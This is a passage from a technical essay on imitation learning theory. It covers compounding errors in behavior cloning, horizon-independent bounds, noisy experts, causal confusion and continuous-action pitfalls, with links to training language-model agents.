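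A simpler argument shows why $H$ drops out. Suppose that all the candidates are deterministic, like the expert, and that the learner adopts any candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of every demonstration. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction $p$ of trajectories passes one such check with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

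$$p = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, about 170 demonstrations are enough to reduce $p$ to 0.1. A single disagreement anywhere in a demonstration rules a candidate out, so a long demonstration is at least as good a check as a short one.

Foster and colleagues also prove a version of this argument, so under these ideal conditions a learner whose loss merely counts wrong actions does about as well as one that uses the logarithmic loss. The advantage of the logarithmic loss is that it also works for policies that choose actions at random. Its guarantee also weakens only slightly when training stops a little short of the optimum. An excess loss of $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per demonstration adds only a term of order $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ to the bound, whereas a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of wrong actions can add $RH\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. Much of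 that difference comes from the units, since the excess loss is a total over a trajectory and the fraction of wrong actions is an average per step.

The theorem shows how the number of demonstrations needed changes with the length of the task, but it can't predict how many a large language model needs. Eight billion parameters stored at 16 bits each allow $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and for a class of that size the formula gives about seven trillion demonstrations for the same target. Developers fine-tune such models on tens of thousands of trajectories, so something else, presumably pretraining, must narrow down the policies that training is likely to pick.

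### Why it doesn't matter who is driving

Suppose either the expert or the learner acts, and at every state it reaches we also draw an action from the other policy without carrying it out. The trajectory-level error $\rho$ is the probability that the two actions differ at least once before the task ends. The key step in the proof is showing that $\rho$ is the same whichever policy acts.

The reason is that as long as both policies choose the same actions, the environment responds in the same way to either. The chance that they agree all the way through is

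$$1-\rho = \sum_{\tau} P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

and swapping $\pi_E$ and $\hat\pi$ leaves this expression unchanged.

The per-step error is not symmetric in this way. In the three-state example with 50 steps, the learner errs at 1% of steps on the expert's states. On its own states it may err at 50% of steps, because half of its runs reach a state where it may choose wrongly every time. But the share of runs with at least one disagreement is 50% in both cases. The trajectory-level error on the expert's states therefore remains a useful guide to the learner's performance even when covariate shift makes the per-step error almost worthless.

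The two policies earn the same reward on runs where they agree throughout. On all other runs, the expert can earn at most $R$ more than the learner, so the learner's loss is at most $R\rho$. For a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, which training has made small. Like the Ross-Bagnell proof, this one assumes nothing about how the learner behaves after a mistake, so the bound is small only because few runs contain a mistake.

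Held-out demonstrations are therefore more useful than the 99% score in the three-state example suggests. That learner would fail half of them if it were scored on whole trajectories instead of single steps. The logarithmic loss is convenient here because it adds up over steps. If the expert is deterministic, the loss summed over each held-out trajectory and averaged across trajectories is an upper limit on $\rho$. An average total of 0.1 guarantees that the learner departs from the expert in at most 10% of runs, whatever their length. The loss per step must average 0.002 to give that total over 50 steps, and 0.0001 over 1,000.

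### How this fits with the quadratic bound

The older analysis first uses learning theory to show that $n$ demonstrations reduce the per-step error $\varepsilon$ to about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, then uses the Ross-Bagnell argument to bound the loss by $RH\varepsilon$. If each step can bring a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound is quadratic in $H$. Foster and colleagues note that neither part of the analysis can be improved in general. However, the two parts are not tight on the same problems.

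Whether the quadratic bound is realistic depends on how mistakes are distributed over trajectories. Suppose the learner departs from the expert in 10% of runs. Its mistakes may be spread out, with one in each of those runs, or bunched, with one at every step of those runs. The table assumes a maximum reward of 1 per step.

| Mistakes | Steps ($H$) | Per-step error ($\varepsilon$) | $\varepsilon H^2$ | Largest possible loss ($\rho H$) |
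|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Spread out | 1,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 100 |
| Bunched | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Bunched | 1,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 100 |

When mistakes are spread out over the task, $\varepsilon H^2$ is an accurate estimate of the loss, but $\varepsilon$ falls as the task gets longer because a longer demonstration gives more examples of a rule that applies at every step. Making the task ten times longer therefore raises the loss tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

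When mistakes are bunched in a few runs, longer demonstrations do not reduce $\varepsilon$, because the steps within a demonstration are not independent. If no demonstration involves a certain build system, a coding agent may go wrong throughout every task that uses it, and making the other demonstrations longer won't help. But these mistakes reduce performance by at most $\varepsilon H$, far less than $\varepsilon H^2$, because they all fall in the same few runs. The $\varepsilon H^2$ bound counts each mistake as if it had ruined a separate run.

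So for a given number of demonstrations, the loss grows linearly in both cases. Quadratic growth would require both mistakes spread over many runs and an $\varepsilon$ that stays constant as the task gets longer. These cannot occur together when the theorem's conditions hold.

### The conditions

Apart from having independent demonstrations and a training run that comes close to the minimum of the loss, the result depends on three things.

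1. The learner's class must contain the expert's policy (realizability).
2. The number of candidate policies must not grow with $H$. This is normally the case if the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it has a separate set for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is the sum of $H$ terms and so grows in proportion to $H$.
3. The total reward must have a fixed maximum. On a pass-or-fail task it is 1, whereas a dense reward, which can bring up to 1 at every step, makes $R$ equal to $H$.

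For a deterministic expert, the last two conditions give four cases, with $|\Pi_1|$ standing for the number of candidate rules at a single step:

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail ($R = 1$) | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ |
| Dense reward ($R = H$) | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ |

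In the earlier example with a million candidates, a learner that chose separately from a million rules at each of 100 steps would need about 111,000 demonstrations instead of 1,400.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the bottom right case, because their expert may follow a different rule at every step. If the expert uses the same lookup table at every step, the loss under dense reward grows only linearly, so the two results don't contradict each other. Foster and colleagues extended the 2021 result for shared linear rules to arbitrary classes of policies and to a training method that developers already used.

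For a finite class, the bound does not depend on $H$ at all. When parameters vary continuously, the analysis must round them, and more finely for longer tasks. For simple parametric families, such as a softmax over linear scores, this adds only a factor of about $\log H$. For more flexible families the bound can grow faster with $H$, and Foster and colleagues leave the best achievable rate open.

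Because $H$ does not appear in the bound, it no longer matters whether one counts tokens or turns. Language-model agents meet two of the three conditions fairly well, since they share weights across steps and mostly face tasks that are close to pass-or-fail. The third condition, realizability, is much more doubtful. Without it, the Hellinger distance itself can grow with $H$, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and Sriraman and colleagues found that noise in the expert's actions can make the number of demonstrations needed grow exponentially.

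Foster and colleagues expect that when generated text degrades with length, the cause is difficulty in making the Hellinger distance small, for example because of the architecture, data or optimization, rather than a basic limit of next-token prediction. This is plausible, but an agent whose trajectory-level distance from its expert grows with the task's length will still do worse on longer tasks, whatever the cause.

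### Experts that choose at random

A language model that generates demonstrations usually samples its words, so it is not deterministic. For such experts the loss falls more slowly as demonstrations accumulate. A coin shows why. If the expert chooses heads 50% of the time and the learner 51%, the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.0001. But if only tails earns a reward of 1, the learner loses 0.01, the square root of that distance. Foster and colleagues' bound for the general case is of order

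$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \frac{R\,\log(n)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices change its expected reward. It is at most $R^2$, so the bound still doesn't depend on $H$ in a pass-or-fail task. But reducing the loss in reward from 0.1 to 0.01 can take up to a hundred times as many demonstrations with a random expert, compared with about ten times as many with a deterministic one.

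An expert may look random when it alternates between equivalent commands, such as `ls -la` and `ls -al`, but this variation adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. If all the expert's variation were of this kind, the slow term would vanish.

Under dense reward, $\sigma$ can be as large as $H$. The number of demonstrations required for a fixed loss then grows with $H^2$, even when the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Growth becomes linear again if no single action raises or lowers the expected reward by more than a fixed amount relative to the expert's average choice.

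### What querying the expert adds

If cloning can avoid quadratic growth on its own, the usual argument for DAgger is weaker. Foster and colleagues show that no method that queries the expert can improve on cloning for every class of policies, even if every mistake is easy to recover from. Their example has two states, one rare and one common. An episode starts in the rare state with probability $1/(56n)$ and in the common state otherwise, and it stays there for all $H$ steps. The two possible experts act alike in the common state and differently in the rare one.

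After $n$ episodes, there is a 98% chance that the learner has never been in the rare state. It then has to choose an action there without knowing the expert's, and a wrong choice loses the reward at every step. The expected loss is therefore of order $H/n$, the same as for cloning under dense reward. Being able to query the expert does not help in that case, because the learner cannot choose its starting state and so never reaches the rare state to query the expert there.

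This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues also give examples in which interaction helps a great deal. DAgger keeps its advantage when each step has its own parameters. In a two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the right response to any first action is easy to learn. A cloned policy must learn the pattern, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn to correct it at the second. Foster and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, but it resembles a real situation in which a weak student cannot reproduce its teacher's first actions but can learn to deal with the consequences of its own.

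Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, question the comparison because it treats a demonstration and a fully labeled rollout as equal effort for the expert, who may have to label 1,000 states in each. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the rollout, and asks the expert to label only that state. With $N$ labels in total and a deterministic expert, its loss is at most of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$, where $\mu$ is the recoverability. Cloning from the same number of labeled steps has a bound of order $RH\log|\Pi|/N$.

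The ratio between the two is $R/\mu$. With 1,000 steps, dense reward and $\mu = 5$, a query could cost up to 200 times as much as a recorded step and still be worth it. The gain was much smaller in simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of these tasks with half as many labels, and gained less on the easier ones. On a pass-or-fail task, $R$ is 1, so the advantage is large only if the expert could recover from a wrong action in nearly every run.

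### Experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks whose length they could vary. In each, they recorded $n$ runs of an expert network and trained a new network on these runs, starting from random weights. The new network had the same architecture as the expert, which guarantees realizability. They also scaled the rewards so that the maximum total reward did not increase with the length of the task.

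In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by moving its joints. Beamrider is an Atari game with the screen image as input and nine possible actions. The demonstrators were deterministic, and the run length $H$ ranged from 50 to 500. The learner's loss relative to the expert was about the same at all lengths in Walker2d and fell somewhat as $H$ grew in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suspect that the longer Beamrider runs helped because they contained more examples.

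Both results agree with the theory, but the two tasks are favorable cases. A walker at step 400 faces much the same problem as at step 40, so additional steps provide more training data without making the task harder. Foster and colleagues chose the tasks for this reason. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning already did well on standard control benchmarks.

The Car task is more like the cliff example. A car moves forward through a grid of lanes, avoiding obstacles, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. After a collision, it can no longer reach the goal. The loss rose slightly with $H$, far less than it would have if the learner had made errors at a constant rate per step.

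In the fourth task, called Dyck after a family of formal languages, a small transformer receives a string of three kinds of brackets and must complete it with exactly $H$ more symbols so that every bracket closes in the right order. One wrong symbol makes the whole string invalid. In this task, the loss clearly did rise with $H$ for a fixed number of demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues explain this by noting that a longer completion can involve more open brackets, so the network has to represent a more complex policy and the effective size of $\Pi$ grows with $H$. As a rough measure of complexity, they used the product of the norms of the expert network's weight matrices. Its logarithm increased considerably with $H$ for Dyck and only a little for Car, in line with the losses. However, this evidence is indirect. The loss could also rise because there are more chances for an error in a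 longer string, which is consistent with an upper bound that doesn't depend on $H$ as long as the loss remains below it.

The experiments provide little support for the logarithmic loss in particular. Training with squared error worked about as well in Walker2d and Car, but failed altogether in Beamrider, probably for numerical reasons. In Walker2d, the score on held-out demonstrations predicted the learner's eventual reward well with the logarithmic loss, but less well with squared error.

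Long jobs for language-model agents probably resemble Dyck more than Walker2d. An agent has to keep track of more files, decisions and unfinished work in a two-day programming task than in a two-hour one, rather than just repeat the same steps more times. Dang and colleagues describe a similar effect in terminal agents. Two policies may behave identically for the first ten commands and differently after that, so training on longer stretches of a session takes more data because there are more distinguishable policies to choose among.

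## Weak learners, noisy experts and continuous actions bring compounding back

The guarantee for cloning with the logarithmic loss assumes that the learner can represent its expert exactly, sees everything the expert sees, and is compared only with the behavior in the recordings. It also assumes actions that the learner can match exactly, such as words but not steering angles. Real agents violate all of these conditions to some degree. The penalty ranges from a factor of about $H$ to growth exponential in $H$, depending on which condition is violated.

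### A student weaker than its teacher

When a small model learns from a much larger one, the most one can ask is that training find the best policy the small model is capable of. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far training falls short of this with a factor $C$:

$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}) \;+\; \text{an error that vanishes with more data}.$$

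The minimum on the right is the distance between the expert and the closest policy in the learner's class. With $C=1$, training eventually finds a policy as close to the expert as that one. For the logarithmic loss, $C$ can provably be of order $H$, and more data does not reduce it.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a student can represent only two policies, and a task succeeds if every action matches the teacher's. The *brittle* policy copies the teacher perfectly on 99% of tasks, but on the remaining 1% it gives the teacher's action only a 10% probability at each step. The *sloppy* policy is perfect on those rare tasks but errs on 2% of steps in the other 99%. The table shows each policy's average logarithmic loss per trajectory and its success rate.

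| Steps ($H$) | Loss, brittle | Loss, sloppy | Success, brittle | Success, sloppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 99% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 20 | 99% | 1% |

Training selects the sloppy policy at every trajectory length because its loss is always lower. The logarithmic loss is unbounded, so a trajectory on which a policy is wrong throughout adds a penalty proportional to its length, even though it counts as only one failure in the success rate. At ten steps, the sloppy policy's squared distance from the teacher is already about ten times the brittle policy's.

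In general, the factor is about $H\log W$, where $W$ is the largest possible ratio of the expert's probability for an action to the student's (here 10). Counting turns instead of tokens doesn't help, since a turn contains many tokens and $W$ is correspondingly larger. If a policy gives zero probability to something the expert does, its loss is infinite, so training rules it out however good it is otherwise. Rohatgi and colleagues remove the dependence on $W$ when the expert's probabilities are available, as they often are when one language model trains another. They mix a very small share of the expert's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm, which leaves a factor of about $H$.

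Replacing the logarithmic loss with another loss that adds up over steps would not remove it either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for any method that chooses the learner's rule for each step without using the expert's rules for later steps, even given the expert's exact policy up to that point. The result also covers forward training, which collects data on the learner's own states. However, the proof assumes separate parameters for each step, and in its tasks the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$. For 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. The proof shows a limit in principle, but the loss in the table is more worrying.

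The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the factor. A statistical technique called the $\rho$-estimator compares candidate policies in pairs by the probabilities they give to whole trajectories, and limits how much any one trajectory can affect the comparison. In the example with 100 steps, it would choose the brittle policy by a wide margin, because the rare tasks could no longer outweigh the other 99%. With this method $C$ is a constant, but finding a policy that compares well with every other policy in the class is impractical for a large network.

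For some kinds of model, there is probably no faster method of the same quality. Rohatgi and colleagues studied a simplified language model that chooses each token by a softmax over fixed features. They show that no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ down to a constant, or to anything that grows much more slowly than a power of $H$, if it is hard to recover a hidden parity rule from examples when some of the answers are wrong. This hardness is a standard assumption in cryptography. The result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$, and it doesn't apply to a student that can see its teacher's probabilities.

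How much a language model loses in this way depends mainly on how close the best student policy is to the teacher. If that policy would depart from the teacher on one task in 10,000, a factor of 50 raises the rate to one in 200, but if it would depart on one in 100, the rate rises to one in two. Foster and colleagues also showed that the factor disappears when the best student policy is close to the teacher by a stricter measure, which heavily penalizes giving a trajectory far less probability than the teacher does. A broadly pretrained model rarely does this for a whole transcript, so it may come closer to meeting the condition than the brittle policy does.

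### Learning what actions are worth

A weak student may not need to copy the expert's choices if it can learn how good the available actions are. Let $Q_E(s,a)$ be the expected total reward if the expert takes over after action $a$ in state $s$. This is the quantity $Q$ from the definition of recoverability, with rewards in place of costs. $Q_E$ can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, an expert may choose between two equivalent commands by a complicated habit, which a cloned policy has to reproduce, but a value function only has to give both commands the same score.

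Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, proved that a learner can succeed by representing only $Q_E$, provided it can query the expert on its own states. It never observes a reward. Their algorithm, OVI, trains the policy one step at a time:

1. Run the policy learned so far to reach states at step $h$, and ask the expert for an action in each.
2. Among all the value functions the learner can represent, find the one that makes the expert's actions look most superior to the learner's.
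3. Shift the learner's probabilities toward actions that this function scores highly.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, average the resulting policies, and move on to step $h+1$.

The true $Q_E$ is one of the candidates in the second step, so if the expert's actions have little advantage even under the least favorable candidate, the learner must be nearly as good as the expert. The guarantee depends on the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. However, the bound on the number of queries grows with $H^5$, and halving the acceptable loss multiplies it by 16. A refined version of the algorithm lowers the growth to $H^3$ and the factor to 4, but doesn't reduce the number of rollouts as much.

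Viano and colleagues constructed two-step tasks in which only two value functions are possible, yet any learner that has only recorded demonstrations and cannot query the expert needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. The cause is again covariate shift. A learner that knows only values may choose an action that looks as good as the expert's but that the expert never takes, and so reach a state for which it has no demonstration.

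Viano and colleagues also tested the idea on four small control tasks, including CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners also had two hidden layers, with between 2 and 64 units in each. Methods that learned from recordings received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods received ten rounds of expert labels on their own trajectories. Each experiment was repeated with 50 random seeds.

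At full width, both behavior cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. Their scores fell as the network shrank, while OVI had the best results across the range of sizes and still did well with two units per layer. An earlier value-based method that used only recordings also deteriorated faster than OVI. DAgger had the same access to the expert as OVI, but expert labels on the states the learner visited did not make up for a network too small to reproduce the expert's choices.

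In a separate artificial environment, OVI reached the expert's reward even though its trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they were at the start. For a language model, $Q_E$ would be something like the probability that the teacher could still finish a partial answer correctly. Whether a method like OVI works at that scale is unknown. Such a method also would not be pure imitation, because it needs expert labels on the learner's own states.

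### An expert that makes mistakes

Suppose the expert would act perfectly but for occasional random slips, and we want a learner as good as the expert without the slips. Sriraman and colleagues model the expert who makes the recordings as

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_E(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_E$ is now the clean expert, $\eta$ is the probability of a slip at each step, and $\nu$ is the distribution of the slips. Cloning can match this noisy expert as well as it can match any other. To match the clean expert from the same recordings, though, the number of demonstrations may have to grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even if the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ exactly. The table gives this factor for three noise levels.

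| Slips per step ($\eta$) | $H=100$ | $H=500$ | $H=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 152 | 23,000 |
| 2% | 7.5 | 24,000 | 590 million |

The factor is the inverse of the probability that a demonstration contains no slips. It stays small while the expert makes fewer than about one slip per trajectory, then rises very quickly. To see why that probability matters, suppose a corridor has 500 rooms, with a choice of two doors in the last one, and a slip in any earlier room takes the expert out of the corridor for good. With 2% noise, only about one demonstration in 24,000 reaches the last room, and the others contain no information about the doors. The learner can easily work out what to do in the earlier rooms, since 98% of the recorded actions there are correct, so it reaches the last room every time and has to guess which door to take.

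Discarding the failed demonstrations would not solve this, because only the same one in 24,000 would remain. Interacting with the expert does solve it, because the learner can walk to the last room itself and ask which door to take. Each answer is right 98% of the time, so a few questions are enough. Sriraman and colleagues prove that with such queries the amount of data needed grows no faster than $H^2$. If the clean expert is deterministic and the slips are not too frequent or too concentrated on one wrong action, the amount does not grow with $H$.

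They tested this on two tasks. In the first, a small transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out intermediate results. They corrupted a nearly perfect expert by giving each token a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one and making every token after the first error random. At that rate, only about one in 1,000 31-token stretches stays uncorrupted.

With the clean expert, behavior cloning learned fastest of the five methods compared. With the noisy expert, neither cloning nor two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned anything, even after more than a million interactions. Both variants of NAIL, the researchers' own method, reached perfect accuracy. Like on-policy distillation, NAIL trains on the learner's own rollouts, but the learner always takes the action it considers most likely instead of sampling one. Sampling would introduce more errors and lead the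 learner back into states where this expert's advice is useless.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. To create noise, Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and none at a temperature of 4.

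When the student learned from the teacher at the lower temperature, every method that used the student's own rollouts did substantially better than cloning. At the higher temperature, the teacher solved nothing, and only one variant of NAIL learned anything useful, while cloning and standard distillation stayed at zero. A student can still learn from such a teacher because raising the temperature does not change how the teacher ranks tokens. When a partial answer is sound, the teacher's probabilities still favor the right next token.

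Neither experiment used data much like ordinary training data. People don't normally collect demonstrations at a temperature of 4, and an expert that writes only random tokens after its first error is nearly the worst case. In the comparison without added noise, the student was also much smaller than its teacher, so cloning's poor result there may instead reflect the student's limits.

For real agents, the factor again depends on whether errors are counted per turn or per token. If 2% of turns contain a slip, the factor for the 52-turn tasks in *OriGent* is only about 2.9. If one token in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong token ruins the rest of a 30,000-token transcript, the factor is about ten trillion. Assuming that a wrong token ruins the rest is far too pessimistic for coding, where a mistyped command usually produces an error message and the expert tries again, so the demonstration still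 contains good actions after the slip.

The theorem also concerns a more ambitious goal than copying the teacher, which is to do what the teacher would have done without mistakes. A student trained on a teacher that solves 60% of its tasks can come close to 60% without needing exponentially many recordings. The theorem is still a serious limit for pure imitation, because when every available expert fails at long tasks through accumulated mistakes, collecting more recordings from the same experts is a very inefficient way to learn to solve those tasks.

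### Information missing from the recordings

A recording shows what the expert did but not always why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy may learn to brake when the light is on and pay little attention to pedestrians. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the policy may never start braking. The light is misleading in the same way as the previous action in the yellow-light example.

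They found the same effect in several Atari games. When they drew the player's previous action on the screen, cloned policies played worse, even though they had strictly more information. Their remedy is to train a policy that can work with any chosen subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by querying the expert or trying the policy out. Spencer and colleagues objected that more varied data could also break the habit, since the learner can see the pedestrian.

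A coding agent could acquire a similar habit. If a teacher nearly always edits a file right after writing that it has found the bug, a student may learn to treat that statement as the signal to edit, even though the student can write it without having found anything. More varied transcripts would help here too, because the earlier part of the transcript shows whether there was evidence for the statement.

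No amount of data helps when the expert relies on something that the learner cannot see. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the Foundations*, show that a sequence model can then develop what they call delusions, in which it mistakes its own actions for evidence about the world. Suppose one of two boxes contains a new prize every round. The expert knows which box it is and always opens that one. In the recordings, whoever opens the left box finds a prize there, so

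$$P(\text{prize on the left}\mid \text{left box opened}) = 1.$$

The learner has no information about where the prizes are, so it opens either box with probability one half, as often as the expert did. If it opens the left box, the probability that the prize is there is still one half, but the learner applies the formula it learned from the recordings and acts as if the prize were certain to be there. If the box is empty, a sensible agent would switch boxes and lose only one round. The recordings contain neither an empty box nor a switch, so the learner may keep opening the left box, and its loss then grows with the number of rounds.

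Ortega and colleagues describe the error in causal terms. The learner should treat its own action as an intervention, which carries no information about hidden facts, rather than as an observation of what a well-informed expert did. They show that a model can learn the difference if the expert provides the actions it would have taken in the situations the learner's actions produce, which is the kind of data DAgger collects.

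Writers usually know things that their text does not explain. A biographer who gives a date of birth has looked it up. A model trained on biographies learns to state dates just as confidently, and after stating a wrong one it may continue as though the date had come from a source. The same problem could arise in demonstrations for coding agents if the teacher could see a hint or the finished solution. The teacher would go directly to the right file, and the student would learn to go directly to a file without the information needed to choose the right one. A larger student would have the same problem, because the missing fact is not in its input. Transcripts that include the expert's searches and reasoning are much safer to copy, because they contain more of the information behind the expert's choices.

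### Continuous actions

A robot's motor command is a number, and a learner can come close to the right number without matching it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) illustrate this with learning an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ exact examples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the correct value, but in the worst case it has zero probability of being exactly right at a new point.

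The trajectory-level error of such a learner is therefore 100% from the start, however small its mistakes are. The proofs for discrete actions bound the loss by the probability of any departure from the expert, so they give no useful guarantee here. The loss depends on whether the small errors die out or grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a learner's errors can compound exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. In their tasks, the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. Yet over $H$ steps, the learner's error in operation can be at least of order $1.05^H$ times the error it could achieve on the expert's states, up to a fixed ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to every method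 that learns from recordings alone, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same amount of randomness in every state.

The proof uses a pair of systems that look the same in the demonstrations. With one choice of its constants, the state has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the learner controls both through commands $u_1$ and $u_2$. The next state is

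$$\begin{aligned}
\text{System A:}\quad & x_1' = 1.2\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 + u_1, & x_2' &= -0.3\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2 + u_2,\\
\text{System B:}\quad & x_1' = -0.95\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 + u_1, & x_2' &= 0.6\,x_2 + u_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Without commands, both systems settle to zero. In the demonstrations $x_1$ is always zero, and the expert in either system uses $u_1 = -0.3\,x_2$ to keep it there. The learner copies this, but it must also choose a response $a\,x_1$ for when $x_1$ is not zero, which the demonstrations do not show. Each step then multiplies $x_1$ by $1.2 + a$ in system A and by $-0.95 + a$ in system B.

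To keep errors from growing, $a$ must be below $-0.2$ in system A and above $-0.05$ in system B. No value of $a$ meets both conditions, and the learner cannot tell which system it is in. With the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, errors grow by 7.5% per step in either system, so an error of one millimeter becomes 1.4 meters after 100 steps. System A is stable on its own only because of the way the two coordinates influence each other, and the copied command $-0.3\,x_2$ cancels part of that influence. The full construction adds another region of the state space, where the learner has to estimate a curved function from limited data, and this produces the first small error in $x_1$.

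Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a system of this kind. As training went on, the networks' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Over long runs, random commands did better than any of the learned policies, because the system is stable without control. If the system is not stable by itself, the theoretical result is worse, and the error can grow like $2^H$ for any learner that has only the expert's recordings, whatever kind of policy it learns.

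Robots trained by imitation nevertheless work in practice, and two common techniques, action chunking and exploratory data collection, help explain why. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that each can prevent errors from growing exponentially under suitable conditions.

With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries them out before looking at its state again. In the example above, the error grows because the learner reacts to $x_1$. During a chunk the learner does not react, so the system's natural stability can shrink the error. For sufficiently long chunks, the total error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The required chunk length depends only logarithmically on how stable and smooth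 the system is, so short chunks are often enough.

In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting several actions but using only the first did not have the same effect. Chunking requires a system that is stable by itself. Many robot arms are stable in this way because the policy only sets a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and corrects disturbances. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal without such a controller, chunking was disastrous.

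The other technique changes the demonstrations. While the expert controls the robot, the software adds random noise to each command before carrying it out, but records the command that the expert intended. This keeps the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so the learner gets the most examples of correcting those errors. Under smoothness conditions, and if the expert can keep the system stable, the ratio of the total error to the error on the demonstrations grows at most linearly with the length of the task.

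Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing noisy runs with ordinary ones, since a learner trained only on noisy runs never sees exactly the path it should follow. On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger, even though it collected all its data in advance, without observing the learner. It failed badly when the recordings contained the noisy commands instead of the intended ones. In the corridor example, the noisy expert's slips were likewise recorded as correct actions. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose as the added noise, with the correct commands calculated from geometry.

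A language model outputs continuous probabilities that never exactly match the teacher's, but the environment receives only the token the model picks. If the teacher gives a certain word probability 0.99 and the student gives it 0.98, the two nearly always write the same word, and the transcript then shows no difference. By contrast, a steering angle that is off by 1% is off in every run. A model that writes text can therefore go for long stretches with no error at all, and the exponential results for motor control do not carry over to a coding agent that types commands.

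They do apply to a language model that controls a robot by writing joint angles as text. Rounding the angles to a fixed number of digits makes exact matches possible, but it also introduces a small error at every step, which an unfavorable system can amplify like any other error.

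## The argument that language models must fail on long outputs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known proponent of the view that language models must fail on long outputs. For a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, drew all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. Each new token has some probability $e$ of taking the model outside that part. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

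$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, half of all answers are wrong after 69 tokens, and only 0.7% of 500-token answers are correct. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models, which generate each token from the ones before it, are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

The formula also gives the chance of walking $n$ steps along the cliff in the earlier example without falling. LeCun's exponential decay is therefore the same compounding-error curve, at lengths where most runs have already failed, rather than an additional effect.

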